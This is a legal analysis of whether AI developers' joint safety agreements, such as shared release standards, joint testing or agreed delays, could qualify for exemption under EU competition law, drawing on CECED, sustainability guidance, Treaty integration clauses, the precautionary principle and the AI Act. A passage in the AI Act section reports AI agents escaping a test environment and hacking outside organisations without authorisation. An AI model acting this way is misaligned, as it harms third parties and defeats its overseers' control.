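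Developers whose agreement does not fit the definition could not use the safe harbour, but this should matter less under the exemption, because the Commission states that sustainability agreements are not a distinct category and must meet the same four conditions as any other agreement. If cleaner water can count as an efficiency under those conditions, fewer epidemics should also be able to. The best reply is that sustainable development is an objective in the EU Treaties and AI safety is not, so the Commission had a legal reason to be generous to sustainability agreements, and developers would have to find a different one.

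### Three kinds of consumer benefit

The 2023 rules are stricter than *CECED* about who must benefit. The Commission lets the parties rely on one or more of three kinds of consumer benefit, provided that consumers in the relevant market are no worse off overall.

**Individual use value** comes from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better, and a model that resists prompt injection protects the bank that uses it.

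**Individual non-use value** comes from a buyer's concern for other people. Someone may choose a washing liquid because it pollutes less, even though it cleans no better. The Commission treats this as a form of quality and lets firms measure it by surveying what consumers would pay. Developers could ask subscribers how much more they would pay, or how much longer they would wait, for a model that had passed a test to check that it does not help users with pathogens. Such answers are unreliable, because people may claim to be more generous than they are when they buy. The Commission therefore wants surveys to provide proper context and warns firms not to attribute their own preferences to their customers. People not yet born count only through this kind of value, because what today's customers would pay includes the value they place on future people.

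**Collective benefits** arise whether or not the buyer cares about them, and they reach a wider section of society. In the Commission's example of less polluting fuel, drivers also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit can compensate them for a higher price. Cotton grown with less water and fertiliser is different because the benefit is local and most people who buy the clothes live elsewhere.

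To rely on a collective benefit, the parties must describe and prove it, define who receives it, and show that their customers substantially overlap with that group or belong to it. They must also show that the customers' share of the benefit outweighs the harm the agreement does to those customers. The Commission has thus adopted the second meaning of the sentence in *CECED*. If the seven-to-one ratio is right and the buyers had saved nothing on electricity, they would have needed about a seventh of the total benefit to break even. Most European households owned a washing machine, so buyers would have had little difficulty receiving that share of the benefit from reduced local air pollution, but much of the benefit of lower carbon emissions goes to people outside Europe.

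A global AI catastrophe is more like the fuel example than the cotton example because it would harm subscribers too. In a country where most people use AI directly or indirectly, the overlap between the developers' customers and the people protected should be substantial. The developers could still count only their customers' share of the averted harm, and that share might be too small to count for much if the danger were confined to one region. An attack on a single country's power grid, for example, would raise the same problem as the cotton example, since most of the harm would fall on people other than the subscribers elsewhere.

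Evidence would be a greater difficulty. The Commission gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. If there are no data for a quantitative analysis, it will consider other evidence of a clear and more than marginal benefit to consumers. Six months later, the Court in *Superleague* asked for "quantifiable" gains, a somewhat less flexible standard, so developers would be unwise to rely on the Commission's approach. The Commission also admits that it has little experience of measuring collective benefits.

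In the Commission's updated version of *CECED*, all manufacturers phase out machines in the three lowest grades, which make up 35% of sales. The average buyer of such a machine pays at least €40–70 more but recovers the money within one to two years. The Commission then adds the environmental benefit, but only for pollution that other rules, such as the EU's cap on carbon emissions, do not already address. So the Commission again avoided deciding in its leading example whether a collective benefit is enough alone, although it says elsewhere in the chapter that collective benefits may sometimes be enough.

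The Netherlands and Austria have treated environmental benefits more generously. In a 2014 policy paper, the Dutch authority counted benefits to future generations and to people in other markets. Austria amended its cartel law in 2021 so that consumers are taken to receive a fair share when an agreement's gains contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. Neither approach was designed for AI safety or binds the Commission.

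### Security and resilience in the newer Commission texts

Since 2023 the Commission has paid more attention to security, mostly in its merger rules. It has also begun issuing informal guidance letters on sustainability agreements. A July 2025 letter concerned port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together, an ordinary environmental project that has little in common with an AI release test.

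On 30 April 2026 the Commission published draft merger guidelines. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* reports that the Commission indicated it might look favourably on mergers that improve supply chain security, critical infrastructure or defence readiness, if they preserve competition. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* reports that the list of consumer benefits extended to privacy, sustainability and resilience, including security of supply. The merging firms would present these benefits in a "theory of benefit", which explains how the merger helps competition and consumers.

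The draft merger guidelines are the clearest sign that the Commission no longer thinks of consumer benefit only as price and quality. But Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* explains that the benefits must be verifiable, result from the merger, and reach the same customers whom the merger would otherwise harm. The last requirement would present developers with the same obstacle as *MasterCard*. The draft also treated resilience as something that larger firms can provide, and Weil's *Scale on up the European Commission publishes its revised merger guidelines* quotes it as saying that such goals "can benefit from a degree of consolidation". Developers that agree to hold back models but stay separate do not gain that scale.

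The Commission adopted the final merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026) reports that they protect innovation and focus more on investment and sustainability. Gaveas (2026), in *ΕΕ*, quotes Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, as saying that markets must remain open, competitive and able to withstand shocks. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that in September she promised more detail on how environmental resilience could help a merger win approval.

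Merger guidelines do not govern agreements under Article 101, but they make it harder for the Commission to argue that resilience is not an economic benefit. Resilience in the sense of security of supply means that customers can keep buying what they need. This supports the argument that preventing a botnet is a benefit because it keeps AI services running. Counting protection for everyone an epidemic might kill would be a much bigger step.

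### CECED and the release standard compared

The release standard is the AI agreement most like the one in *CECED*, because both keep products that fall below a common minimum off the market.

| Point | *CECED* | Release standard |
|---|---|---|
| Market coverage | About 90%, later 95% | Depends on which developers sign |
| Products withheld | The least efficient grades, 10–11% of sales | Any model that fails, possibly the most capable |
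| Source of the test | Public EU energy label | Developers or outside testers |
| Gain for buyers | Lower bills, repaying the cost in 9–40 months | Protection from faults that affect users |
| Gain for outsiders | Less pollution from each wash | Lower chance of a rare disaster |
| Value of that gain | With the other benefits to society, over seven times the added purchase cost | No accepted figure |
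| Competition that remains | Price, brand and other features | Price, speed and the abilities of models that pass |

The analogy works best in explaining why a weaker measure would fail. The Commission considered three alternatives in *CECED*: an industry-wide target, information campaigns and the EU's ecolabel. It thought powerful retailers could undermine an industry-wide target by concentrating their orders on the cheaper, less efficient machines. Information campaigns were not enough because buyers do not take into account the harm that pollution does to others when they choose a machine. The ecolabel did nothing about the worst machines because it only rewarded the best ones.

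AI developers could make much the same argument. A large business customer could look for a developer willing to sell a model that had failed testing, and published test results would not deter a buyer who does not bear the danger to strangers. An award for the safest model would not take the most dangerous one off the market. As under *Wouters*, though, the developers would have to show what the standard adds to the AI Act.

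The analogy with *CECED* is weaker when it comes to the test. The washing-machine makers decided which machines to phase out by using grades that EU law had already defined, and anyone could check a machine against them. If developers design their own test, they can set it to suit their models, and they invite the objection that defeated the skating union. A test from a public body or an established standards organisation would bring the release standard much closer to *CECED*.

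High market coverage may also reduce catastrophic AI risk less than it reduces pollution. If manufacturers with 95% of the market stop selling wasteful machines, pollution from new machines falls roughly in proportion. Catastrophic AI risk may not fall in proportion, because a single developer outside the agreement could release a model that helps someone make a pathogen and start an epidemic, even if all the others held back. The developers would have to show either that every company capable of building such a model had signed, or that each model withheld reduces the risk by itself. The second is plausible for misuse, since fewer dangerous models give fewer people the opportunity, but the percentage reduction in risk could be much smaller than the signatories' market share.

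*CECED* removed the lowest grades of washing machine, and buyers could immediately choose better machines that were already on sale. A release standard may instead withhold the most capable model, which has no better substitute, until its developer has made it safe. Subscribers therefore lose more than washing machine buyers did, so the benefit has to be larger to compensate them.

The developers would find the size of the benefit hardest to prove. In CECED, the Commission could calculate its ratio of benefits to costs because it knew roughly how much electricity a machine used, how much pollution a power station produced and what a tonne of that pollution cost. For the botnet, the developers have Amodei's estimate of the damage, but no comparable estimate of how much a failed release test would lower the chance of that damage.

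## Relying on the Treaty's policy-integration clauses

The Commission's generosity towards environmental agreements has a basis in Article 11 TFEU, an "integration clause" that requires the EU to build environmental protection into its policies. If a similar clause covered AI safety, developers could argue that the Treaty supports a wide reading of the first condition. They would also have an easier case under paragraph 42 of the 2004 Guidelines, where the Commission leaves room for the goals of other Treaty provisions.

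### The argument from Article 11

The argument has three steps:

1. An integration clause binds the EU institutions whenever they define a policy or carry it out.
2. Competition is an EU policy, and deciding whether an agreement meets Article 101(3) is part of carrying it out.
3. If Article 101(3) contains an open phrase, such as "economic progress", the institutions should read it with the clause's goal in view.

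Holmes (2020), in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law*, defends the first two steps by pointing out that Article 11 makes no exception for competition. The clause also grew stronger. In 1986, the Treaties made environmental protection only a "component" of other policies. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created a duty to integrate environmental protection into those policies, and the Amsterdam Treaty extended the duty to all areas of EU action. Galli and Santoni (2026), who are more cautious, agree in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* that Article 11 binds the Commission and the national authorities when they apply Article 101.

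The third step is harder. Kingston (2011), in *Why environmental protection goals should play a role in EU competition policy*, makes a "legal systematic argument" that treats the competition rules as part of the wider Treaty system. This fits how the EU courts interpret the law. *Agreements That Mitigate Climate Change and the Prohibition of Anticompetitive Agreements* explains that the courts start with a provision's wording, then look at its context and aims, and then read it in the light of the Treaties as a whole. Clear wording prevails over other considerations, but the phrase "economic progress" is not clear.

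The best example of the third step comes from public procurement. In *Concordia Bus* (C-513/99, 2002), Helsinki had given bidders for a bus contract extra points if their buses were quiet and emitted little nitrogen oxide. EU law allowed the city to choose the "economically most advantageous" tender. The Court of Justice relied partly on the environmental clause when it held that this phrase did not limit the city to purely economic criteria. The same reasoning arguably allows "economic progress" in Article 101(3) to include cleaner air.

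The Court also required the criteria to be linked to the bus service the city was buying. A release standard would probably pass a similar test, because it concerns the safety of the models on sale. An agreed delay has a weaker link, since it applies whether or not anyone has found a fault in a particular model.

Nowag's *Competition Law's Sustainability Gap?* (2022) cites *Concordia Bus* and two judgments on state aid, which the Treaty regulates in its chapter on competition. In one, *Austria v Commission* (C-594/18 P, 2020), Austria challenged the Commission's approval of British aid for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. The Court of Justice upheld the approval but confirmed that the environmental clause applies to state aid, so the Commission may not approve aid for an activity that breaks EU environmental law.

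In *Austria v Commission*, the Court used the clause to limit what the Commission may approve. Nowag calls this preventative integration. In supportive integration, an authority interprets the competition rules to allow a measure that serves the clause's goal. AI developers need supportive integration, so the case gives them little help.

The other judgment, *British Aggregates* (T-210/02, 2006), concerned a British levy on quarried materials such as sand and gravel. The Court of Justice set the judgment aside in 2008, holding that an environmental aim does not take a selective tax measure outside the prohibition on state aid, but that the Commission can consider the aim when it decides whether to approve the aid. Article 101 similarly has a prohibition followed by an exemption. By analogy, developers should use an integration clause to argue for exemption under Article 101(3), not to argue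 that their agreement falls outside Article 101(1).

### Whether a clause can create a benefit

Lawyers disagree about how far the third step goes. Holmes uses Cyril Ritter's distinction between a minimalist view, that competition law only has to avoid conflicts with other EU policies, and a maximalist view, that authorities should interpret competition law to advance those policies as far as possible. Holmes holds the maximalist view. A minimalist could say that refusing to exempt an environmental agreement creates no conflict, because the EU can still pursue the same goal through legislation.

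Galli and Santoni take a position between these two. They think Article 11 prevents an authority from treating the environment as irrelevant, but that competition law should support goals defined by other EU rules rather than define them itself. They cite a study of 4,048 court judgments, opinions, Commission decisions and speeches from 1960 to 2022. Among the decisions that dealt with sustainability, 83% of those by the Commission endorsed it as a goal of competition law, compared with only 29% of those by the EU courts. The courts may therefore be less receptive than the Commission to developers who rely on these clauses.

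Even most supporters of integration do not claim that a clause creates a separate ground for exemption. Nowag rejects what he calls "wild balancing", in which an authority weighs the environment against competition in the abstract. The weighing must take place within the competition provisions, so the parties may need to express an environmental benefit in competition-law terms.

The Court of Justice took a similar position on sport in *Superleague*. It accepted that the special characteristics of sport may be relevant under Article 101, but only within the article's existing conditions. If the Court treats other goals in the same way, an integration clause can help a judge choose between two plausible meanings of "economic progress". An agreement must still meet all four conditions, so an agreed delay that met the first could still fail the second. The clause is still useful to developers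 because the narrow and wide readings conflict over the first condition.

Holmes also has a moral argument. Climate change is an existential threat, so where the Treaties allow more than one interpretation, he thinks authorities should choose the one that does most to fight it. Developers could say almost the same about catastrophic AI risk. However, the moral argument only affects the choice between interpretations that the Treaties permit. Holmes relies on Article 11 to show that his is one of them, and developers have to find a different provision to show the same for theirs.

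### How the possible clauses compare

No Treaty provision mentions AI safety. The provisions that might cover it differ in what they protect and in how firmly they bind the EU. The table includes two articles of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal value as the Treaties.

| Provision | What it protects | What the EU must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 TFEU | The environment | Integrate its protection into EU policies |
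| Charter Article 37 | The environment | Integrate a high level of protection into EU policies |
| Article 168(1) TFEU | Human health | Ensure a high level of protection in all EU policies |
| Charter Article 35 | Human health | The same as Article 168(1) |
| Article 9 TFEU | Human health, employment and social protection, among others | Take these requirements into account |
| Article 12 TFEU | Consumers | Take their protection into account |
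| Article 7 TFEU | All the EU's objectives | Ensure that its policies are consistent |

A provision's place in the Treaty matters as well as its wording. In *Superleague*, the Court of Justice noted that Article 165 TFEU, on education and sport, is in Part Three of the Treaty, among individual policies, rather than among the "provisions having general application" in Part One. It added that the EU can only support and supplement what member states do in sport. An authority applying Article 101 therefore has no duty to take the aims of Article 165 into account. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Court was rejecting its Advocate General's broader interpretation.

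Articles 7, 9, 11 and 12 pass this test because they are in Part One. Article 168 is in Part Three, so developers who rely on it have to explain why the Court would not treat health as it treated sport.

### Health as the closest substitute

Developers could give two answers that seem strong enough to distinguish health from sport. First, Article 168(1), on health, extends to "all Union policies and activities", whereas Article 165, on sport, contains nothing comparable. Second, the sentence containing those words also appears in Article 35 of the Charter, and the official explanation reproduced on charter.humanrights.at confirms that the drafters took it from Article 168(1).

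The division of powers between the EU and the member states is less helpful. Under Article 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the EU only supports national action to improve human health. But Article 4 gives the EU shared power over "common safety concerns in public health matters". An engineered disease that crosses borders would fall more naturally under Article 4, and Article 168 refers to serious cross-border threats to health.

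Article 9 avoids the problem of location, but its wording is weaker, because an authority can take health requirements into account and still decide that another consideration matters more. Together, the two articles give developers a respectable argument that the EU must consider preventing an epidemic when it applies Article 101. No EU court appears to have used either article to widen the first condition.

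The health clauses fit other catastrophes less well. If a botnet shuts down hospital computers, patients may die, but most of the cost in Amodei's estimate would presumably be economic damage. A model that escapes human control and kills people harms their health, but if every threat to life were a health matter, the clauses would also cover road design and building standards. The wording does not exclude that result, so a court might accept it, but that would go well beyond the usual subjects of EU health policy, such as disease, medicines and food.

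Article 11 may cover a few AI catastrophes directly. If an AI system helped someone sabotage a chemical plant, the sabotage could poison a river, and preventing this would protect the environment in the ordinary sense. Article 191(1) also lists protecting human health among the aims of environmental policy, but developers would be stretching Article 11 if they used it for a pandemic that harmed only people.

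### Consumers, consistency and disasters

Article 12 requires the EU to take consumer protection into account, and Article 169 mentions consumers' health and safety. These provisions strengthen the claim that a safer model benefits its buyers, but that claim already holds under the narrow reading. They do little to support counting benefits to people who don't buy the model. Article 169 also protects consumers' economic interests, which an agreed delay would harm.

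Article 7's duty of consistency covers any EU objective. Holmes uses it to argue that authorities must balance conflicting goals, but Galli and Santoni regard such general references to consistency as a weaker basis than Article 11. The duty doesn't determine which objective should prevail. Opponents of an agreed delay could also rely on Article 7, because Article 3(3) of the Treaty on European Union makes promoting scientific and technological advance an EU objective. Article 7 also confines the EU to the powers member states have given it, so developers can't use it to add a new objective to the Treaties.

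Article 196, on civil protection, comes closest to describing an AI catastrophe. It directs the EU to encourage member states to cooperate in preventing natural and man-made disasters. Without it, developers would have no Treaty provision aimed at preventing events such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They could cite it under the more generous interpretation of paragraph 42.

Article 196, on civil protection, is not an integration clause. It is in Part Three of the Treaty, and Article 6 lists civil protection alongside sport as an area where the EU only supports member states. After *Superleague*, an authority could probably consider disaster prevention under Article 101 but would have no duty to do so.

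### Precaution beyond the environment

The Treaty mentions the precautionary principle only in Article 191(2), on environmental policy. The principle allows a public authority to act against a serious risk before science has fully established it. It would help AI developers with their hardest problem, proving the size of a risk that has not yet caused a catastrophe.

EU institutions have long applied the principle outside environmental policy. In a resolution reproduced by Agence Europe, the Council stated that the principle also covers human, animal and plant health. The Council suggested considering whether to write it into the Treaty's provisions on health and consumers, but the member states never added it.

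The leading case is *Pfizer* (T-13/99, 2002). In 1998, the Council banned four antibiotics from animal feed because it feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to them and pass this resistance to bacteria in humans. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the antibiotics, virginiamycin. Pfizer and another producer, Alpharma, accused the institutions of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons instead of assessing the science, according to a court press release republished by Times Higher Education.

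The Court of First Instance dismissed both challenges. According to *The Precautionary Principle*, a German Law Journal article, the Court stressed that the principle applies to decisions that protect human health within agricultural policy. This supports the argument about integration, because the Court applied a principle from environmental policy to a health risk in agriculture. The Court also held that an authority may act without conclusive proof of a risk, but not if the risk is purely hypothetical.

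The same court went further in *Artegodan* (T-74/00, 2002), a case about Commission decisions ordering the withdrawal of several anti-obesity drugs. It described precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers public health, safety and the environment and puts these interests before economic ones. The word "safety" is useful to AI developers, since it could cover loss of control as well as disease. But the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals because the Commission had exceeded its powers and had relied only on a change in expert opinion about whether the drugs worked. On appeal, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment solely because the Commission had exceeded its powers, so it did not endorse the broad definition of precaution.

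Both cases concern public authorities that restricted what companies could sell. AI developers would be companies asking permission to restrict themselves and, in effect, their customers. The difference matters because rival developers lack democratic legitimacy and political responsibility. The Court relied on these qualities in *Pfizer* when it allowed the institutions to depart from the advice of their own scientific committee, explaining that the institutions have them and that experts, despite their scientific authority, do not.

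Developers could answer that public authority would stay with the Commission or a court, which would decide whether the agreement meets Article 101(3) and could apply the precautionary principle when assessing their evidence. Developers could then support their claim with incomplete but serious evidence of danger, such as test results that show a model giving a novice real help with a pathogen. This seems a reasonable use of the principle, but developers would still bear the burden of proof under Regulation 1/2003 and have to show that their agreement reduces the risk.

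In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the Commission also said that protective measures should be proportionate and open to review as the science improves. A release standard that the parties revise as tests improve fits the principle better than a fixed delay does.

### The Charter and the right to life

The strongest language is in Article 2 of the Charter, which gives everyone the right to life. The equivalent article of the European Convention on Human Rights can require states to protect people from dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people, because the authorities had known of the danger and failed to act. AI developers could argue that the EU has a similar duty to protect people from dangerous models, and that refusing to exempt an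 agreement that protects them would conflict with that duty.

The argument depends on whether the EU has other ways to protect people. If it can do so through legislation, as it has begun to with the AI Act, refusing an exemption does not deprive them of protection. The right to life would matter more if a specific danger were close, no public body could act in time, and an agreement between developers were the only effective response.

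Articles 35 and 37 of the Charter have less legal force than their wording suggests. Some Charter provisions contain principles rather than individual rights, and under Article 52 courts can use these only to interpret and review acts that implement them. The official explanations give Article 37 as an example. In *Deutsches Weintor* (C-544/10, 2012), the Court of Justice relied on the sentence about health protection in Article 35 when it upheld an EU ban on health claims for wine. It was defending legislation against a business, and AI developers would ask it to do roughly the opposite. Articles 35 and 37 are therefore also aids to interpretation. They add weight to Articles 168 and 11 TFEU but do nothing that those articles don't already do.

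### What the AI Act adds

The Treaties do not mention AI, but the AI Act describes catastrophic AI risk. The Act's aims, listed in Article 1, include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and difficulty keeping models under human control.

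The duties in Article 55 remain in force. Constantin reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in summer 2026, left them unchanged. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce them.

Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying on 14 October that the AI Office had begun enforcement by requesting information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies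 had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

Developers can infer from this that the EU treats catastrophic AI risk as a public concern. The AI Act cannot amend the Treaty, and strictly speaking it does not satisfy paragraph 42, which refers to goals in Treaty provisions. But in *CILFIT* (283/81, 1982), the Court of Justice said that judges should interpret EU law in light of its "state of evolution" when they apply it. A judge deciding what "economic progress" means in 2026 could reasonably take into account that the legislator now regards such risks as a threat to the internal market. The legislator's view also makes the harm seem more closely connected to economic life than if only the developers had claimed a connection.

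The opposite inference is that the legislator has left the matter to public authorities, because it balanced safety against innovation, set the duties and gave a public office the power to enforce them. Article 114 TFEU, the AI Act's main legal basis, supports this view. It requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes laws on health, safety, the environment and consumers. The article thus places general safety beside the environment, but as a standard for legislation. On this view, the natural remedy for developers who think the law is too weak is to ask for a stronger one.

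The second inference is convincing against an agreed delay. The AI Act contains no general limit on capabilities, and one of its aims is to support innovation, so developers who agreed on a cap would be replacing the legislator's compromise with their own. The inference is less convincing against joint testing, because the Act provides for cooperation. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up codes of practice, which developers can then rely on to show that they comply. A release standard developed through such a code would have some public supervision, but Article 101 could still apply to it.

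The recent incidents complicate both inferences. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act's exemption for research covers testing, and the OpenAI agent escaped during testing. If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves a gap that a joint testing agreement could fill with common rules on containment. Even if the legislator left research unregulated on purpose, as an opponent could argue, it presumably did so to spare researchers regulatory burdens, and rules that stop a model from breaking into other companies' systems need not limit what researchers study.

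### The remaining gap with environmental goals

The gap between environmental goals and AI safety depends on the type of catastrophe and is narrowest for an engineered epidemic, because health also has strong legal support. It has a general clause, a more specific duty that covers all policies, a Charter article and case law applying the precautionary principle. The environment has a more forceful general clause and judgments that apply it to state aid, but these are differences of degree.

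The Commission has also shown that a benefit does not need a clause as strong as Article 11 to count. Its 2023 sustainability rules cover a living income for workers, and the nearest general clause for that is the reference to social protection in Article 9. The same article refers to the protection of health, with the same force. An authority that can count a living income under the first condition would struggle to explain why it cannot count fewer deaths from disease.

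The policy-integration clauses offer less support when the risk is a botnet that mainly causes economic damage. Developers could cite Article 196 and the AI Act, but neither requires an authority to consider disaster prevention when it applies Article 101. Their stronger argument is that the agreement keeps AI services running.

Loss of human control is the hardest risk to fit within the policy-integration clauses. The health clauses cover it only if every threat to life counts as a health matter, and the description of precaution in *Artegodan* covers it only if "safety" has its ordinary meaning. The AI Act's preamble expressly refers to the danger, but a preamble has no binding force of its own. A court could build an argument from these sources, whereas for environmental risks it could simply start from Article 11.

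## Whether slowing AI development can count as technical progress

The text of Article 101 makes it difficult to count an agreed delay as technical progress, even if the Treaty's other goals favour a wide reading of the first condition. Article 101(1)(b) lists limits on "technical development" among the prohibited practices, while the first condition can be met by promoting technical progress. Developers who agree to cap their models' capabilities therefore seem to be claiming as a benefit the same restriction that Article 101(1)(b) treats as a harm.

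### How far the two provisions conflict

The conflict is not absolute, because Article 101(3) exists to exempt agreements that Article 101(1) would otherwise prohibit. In *Matra Hachette*, the Court of First Instance said that in principle no anticompetitive practice is beyond exemption. Firms also often limit one line of development to advance another, and the Commission's 2023 block exemption for research exempts a category of such agreements in advance. Under it, rivals with modest market shares can run a joint project and promise not to pursue the same research separately until it ends. Each gives up some technical development, but the project should produce some in return. An agreed delay in AI development includes no such project unless the developers add one.

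The two provisions also use different words. "Development" can describe change in any direction, whereas "progress" implies change for the better, and the French and German versions of the Treaty make the same distinction. A lawyer could therefore argue that a more dangerous model is a development but not progress. This would be a weak basis for an exemption, since nothing suggests that the drafters chose the words for this purpose. But the difference in wording does show that an agreement can limit development and still promote progress without contradicting the text.

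Developers could also rely on economic progress alone, because the first condition covers technical *or* economic progress. Preventing the botnet in Amodei's scenario sounds more like economic than technical progress. But the claim would then depend entirely on whether averted harm to outsiders counts. Showing technical progress as well would give developers another argument if it doesn't.

### The car emissions cartel

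A case about diesel cars is the best guide to how the Commission treats limits on technical development. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants. Carmakers can remove much of them by injecting urea, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust gas. The car carries AdBlue in a separate tank, so a small tank and a long distance between refills limit how much the car can inject per kilometre.

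IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition* says that German carmakers held regular technical meetings about this system. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter its competition department sent on the day of the decision, says that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges between June 2009 and October 2014. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* explains that this removed uncertainty about what each firm would do. A carmaker has less reason to fit a large tank if it knows its rivals will fit small ones.

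The Commission found a restriction by object. It reasoned that the firms had restricted competition on features that mattered to customers and had limited the development of exhaust cleaning that went beyond legal requirements. EU Reporter quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, as saying the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong".

Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* puts the fines on BMW and the Volkswagen group at €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021). The Commission also reduced the fines by 20% because the case was new. It had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or sharing of markets or customers, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel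 manufacturers fined by European Commission*. AI developers should not expect the same discount, since they now have this decision as a warning.

BMW Group states in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it consistently built its tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. The Commission still fined BMW, because a restriction by object does not depend on effects. A developer that agreed to a delay and then exceeded the cap could therefore still be liable for the agreement.

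### Holding back the danger instead of the safeguard

The carmakers held back a safeguard. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement to do no more safety testing than Article 55 of the AI Act requires. An agreement to delay AI development would instead hold back the source of the danger, so developers could argue that the conduct condemned in the case was the opposite of what they propose.

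This difference probably matters little when an authority classifies the agreement. The Commission's reasons concerned product features, customer choice and technical development, and a cap on AI capabilities restricts all three. The difference could matter more under the first condition of Article 101(3). The carmakers offered the public no obvious benefit, and they settled and acknowledged liability, so the Commission did not have to decide a contested claim for exemption. Whether firms can promote technical progress by holding back a dangerous technology remains open.

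Dangerous AI capabilities are also hard to separate from protective ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a criminal break into a hospital's network or help the hospital fix the flaws first. A cap on that ability would limit both uses. The more a capability serves defence, the more an agreement to delay it resembles the emissions cartel.

The same case offers AI developers some reassurance. In its letter, the competition department listed eight other kinds of cooperation between the carmakers that it saw no reason to investigate further, and five of them have fairly close AI counterparts.

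| What the carmakers did | Why the department did not pursue it | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a shared software platform for injecting AdBlue | Each firm configured it for its own cars, and it did not appear to make cleaning less effective | Shared test software that each developer runs on its own models |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each firm could demand more | A release standard that each developer can exceed |
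| Focused joint research on one cleaning system | Each firm could develop and sell other systems | Joint research on one kind of safeguard |
| Discussed where drivers would refill | The firms shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form | Pooled statistics on incidents |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They limited it to influencing legislation | A joint request for a legal limit on capabilities |

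The letter states the department's view and is not a Commission decision, so a developer could not treat it as binding. It still shows that officials accepted common minimums and shared tools, but not an understanding about how far each firm would go.

### Safer technology as technical progress

Developers can answer the textual difficulty by arguing that a technology also progresses when it becomes safer. The tyre example in the Guidelines and the car glass in *Asahi/Saint-Gobain* support this for safety that protects the user. The emissions case also supports it for safety that protects people outside the market. If carmakers limited technical development by holding back cleaner exhausts, then making exhausts cleaner must be technical development, even though most people who breathe the cleaner air did not buy the car.

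The Commission named cleaning beyond the legal minimum as a feature in its own right, though an authority could point out that it also described tank size and refill range as features that mattered to customers. The case still gives developers a good argument that protecting outsiders can be part of technical progress, but it concerns the prohibition, not the exemption.

The reply is strongest for joint testing, because developers who find a weakness together and learn how to repair it know how to build something they could not build before. It also works for the release standard if developers repair the models that fail. It is weak for an agreed delay, because a model does not become safer when its developer stops improving it. Requiring developers to spend the time on safeguards would raise the same question as under the Guidelines, namely why they also need the delay.

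A more ambitious version of this reply relies on "differential technological development", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the pace, so a society that develops defences first has made more progress than one that develops the danger first. This is the best account of why a delay might be progress, and a judge could reasonably accept it. But it requires both slowing the dangerous technology and speeding up the defences. An agreement that does only the first leaves their order unchanged, unless others are already developing the defences faster.

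### Comparing the delay with the world after an accident

Developers could also argue that an authority should not assume progress would continue uninterrupted without a delay, because a serious accident might interrupt it. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum and closed its own plants, although the accident had happened in Soviet Ukraine. An AI disaster could produce a similar reaction, so a short delay now that reduces this risk might lead to more technical progress over twenty years.

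The form of this argument is sound, since the Commission made a similar comparison in *CECED*. But the loss from a delay is certain, while the accident is only possible. Suppose a delay would set progress back one year and an accident would set it back ten. The delay then increases expected progress only if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than ten percentage points. If an accident would end research permanently, a much smaller reduction would be enough, though the developers would still need evidence for it.

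They would also have to show that the delay reduces the risk and does not merely postpone it. If every developer waits a year and then builds the same model with the same safeguards, an accident is as likely as before but would happen a year later. A year without a disaster benefits the public, but it does not improve the technology. Progress in this sense depends on what people do with the year, such as developers building safeguards, network operators repairing their systems or legislators passing a law.

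Another weakness of the argument is that it would also apply to other industries. Makers of aircraft, medicines or chemicals could agree to stop improving their products on the grounds that an accident would set their industry back. AI developers would need evidence that AI accidents are unusually likely or unusually hard to recover from. They could offer both kinds of evidence, but an authority would be right to ask for it before accepting a comparison with a disaster that has not happened.

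### Redirecting effort or stopping it

The most convincing reply distinguishes the release standard, which redirects effort towards safety, from a fixed cap, which only stops one kind of effort and leaves open what will replace it. Under the release standard, a developer whose model fails can still sell it once the fault is repaired, and the first developer to do so gains an advantage over its rivals. Developers therefore have a reason to spend more on safeguards. A fixed cap does not reward that spending, because even a developer with excellent safeguards must wait.

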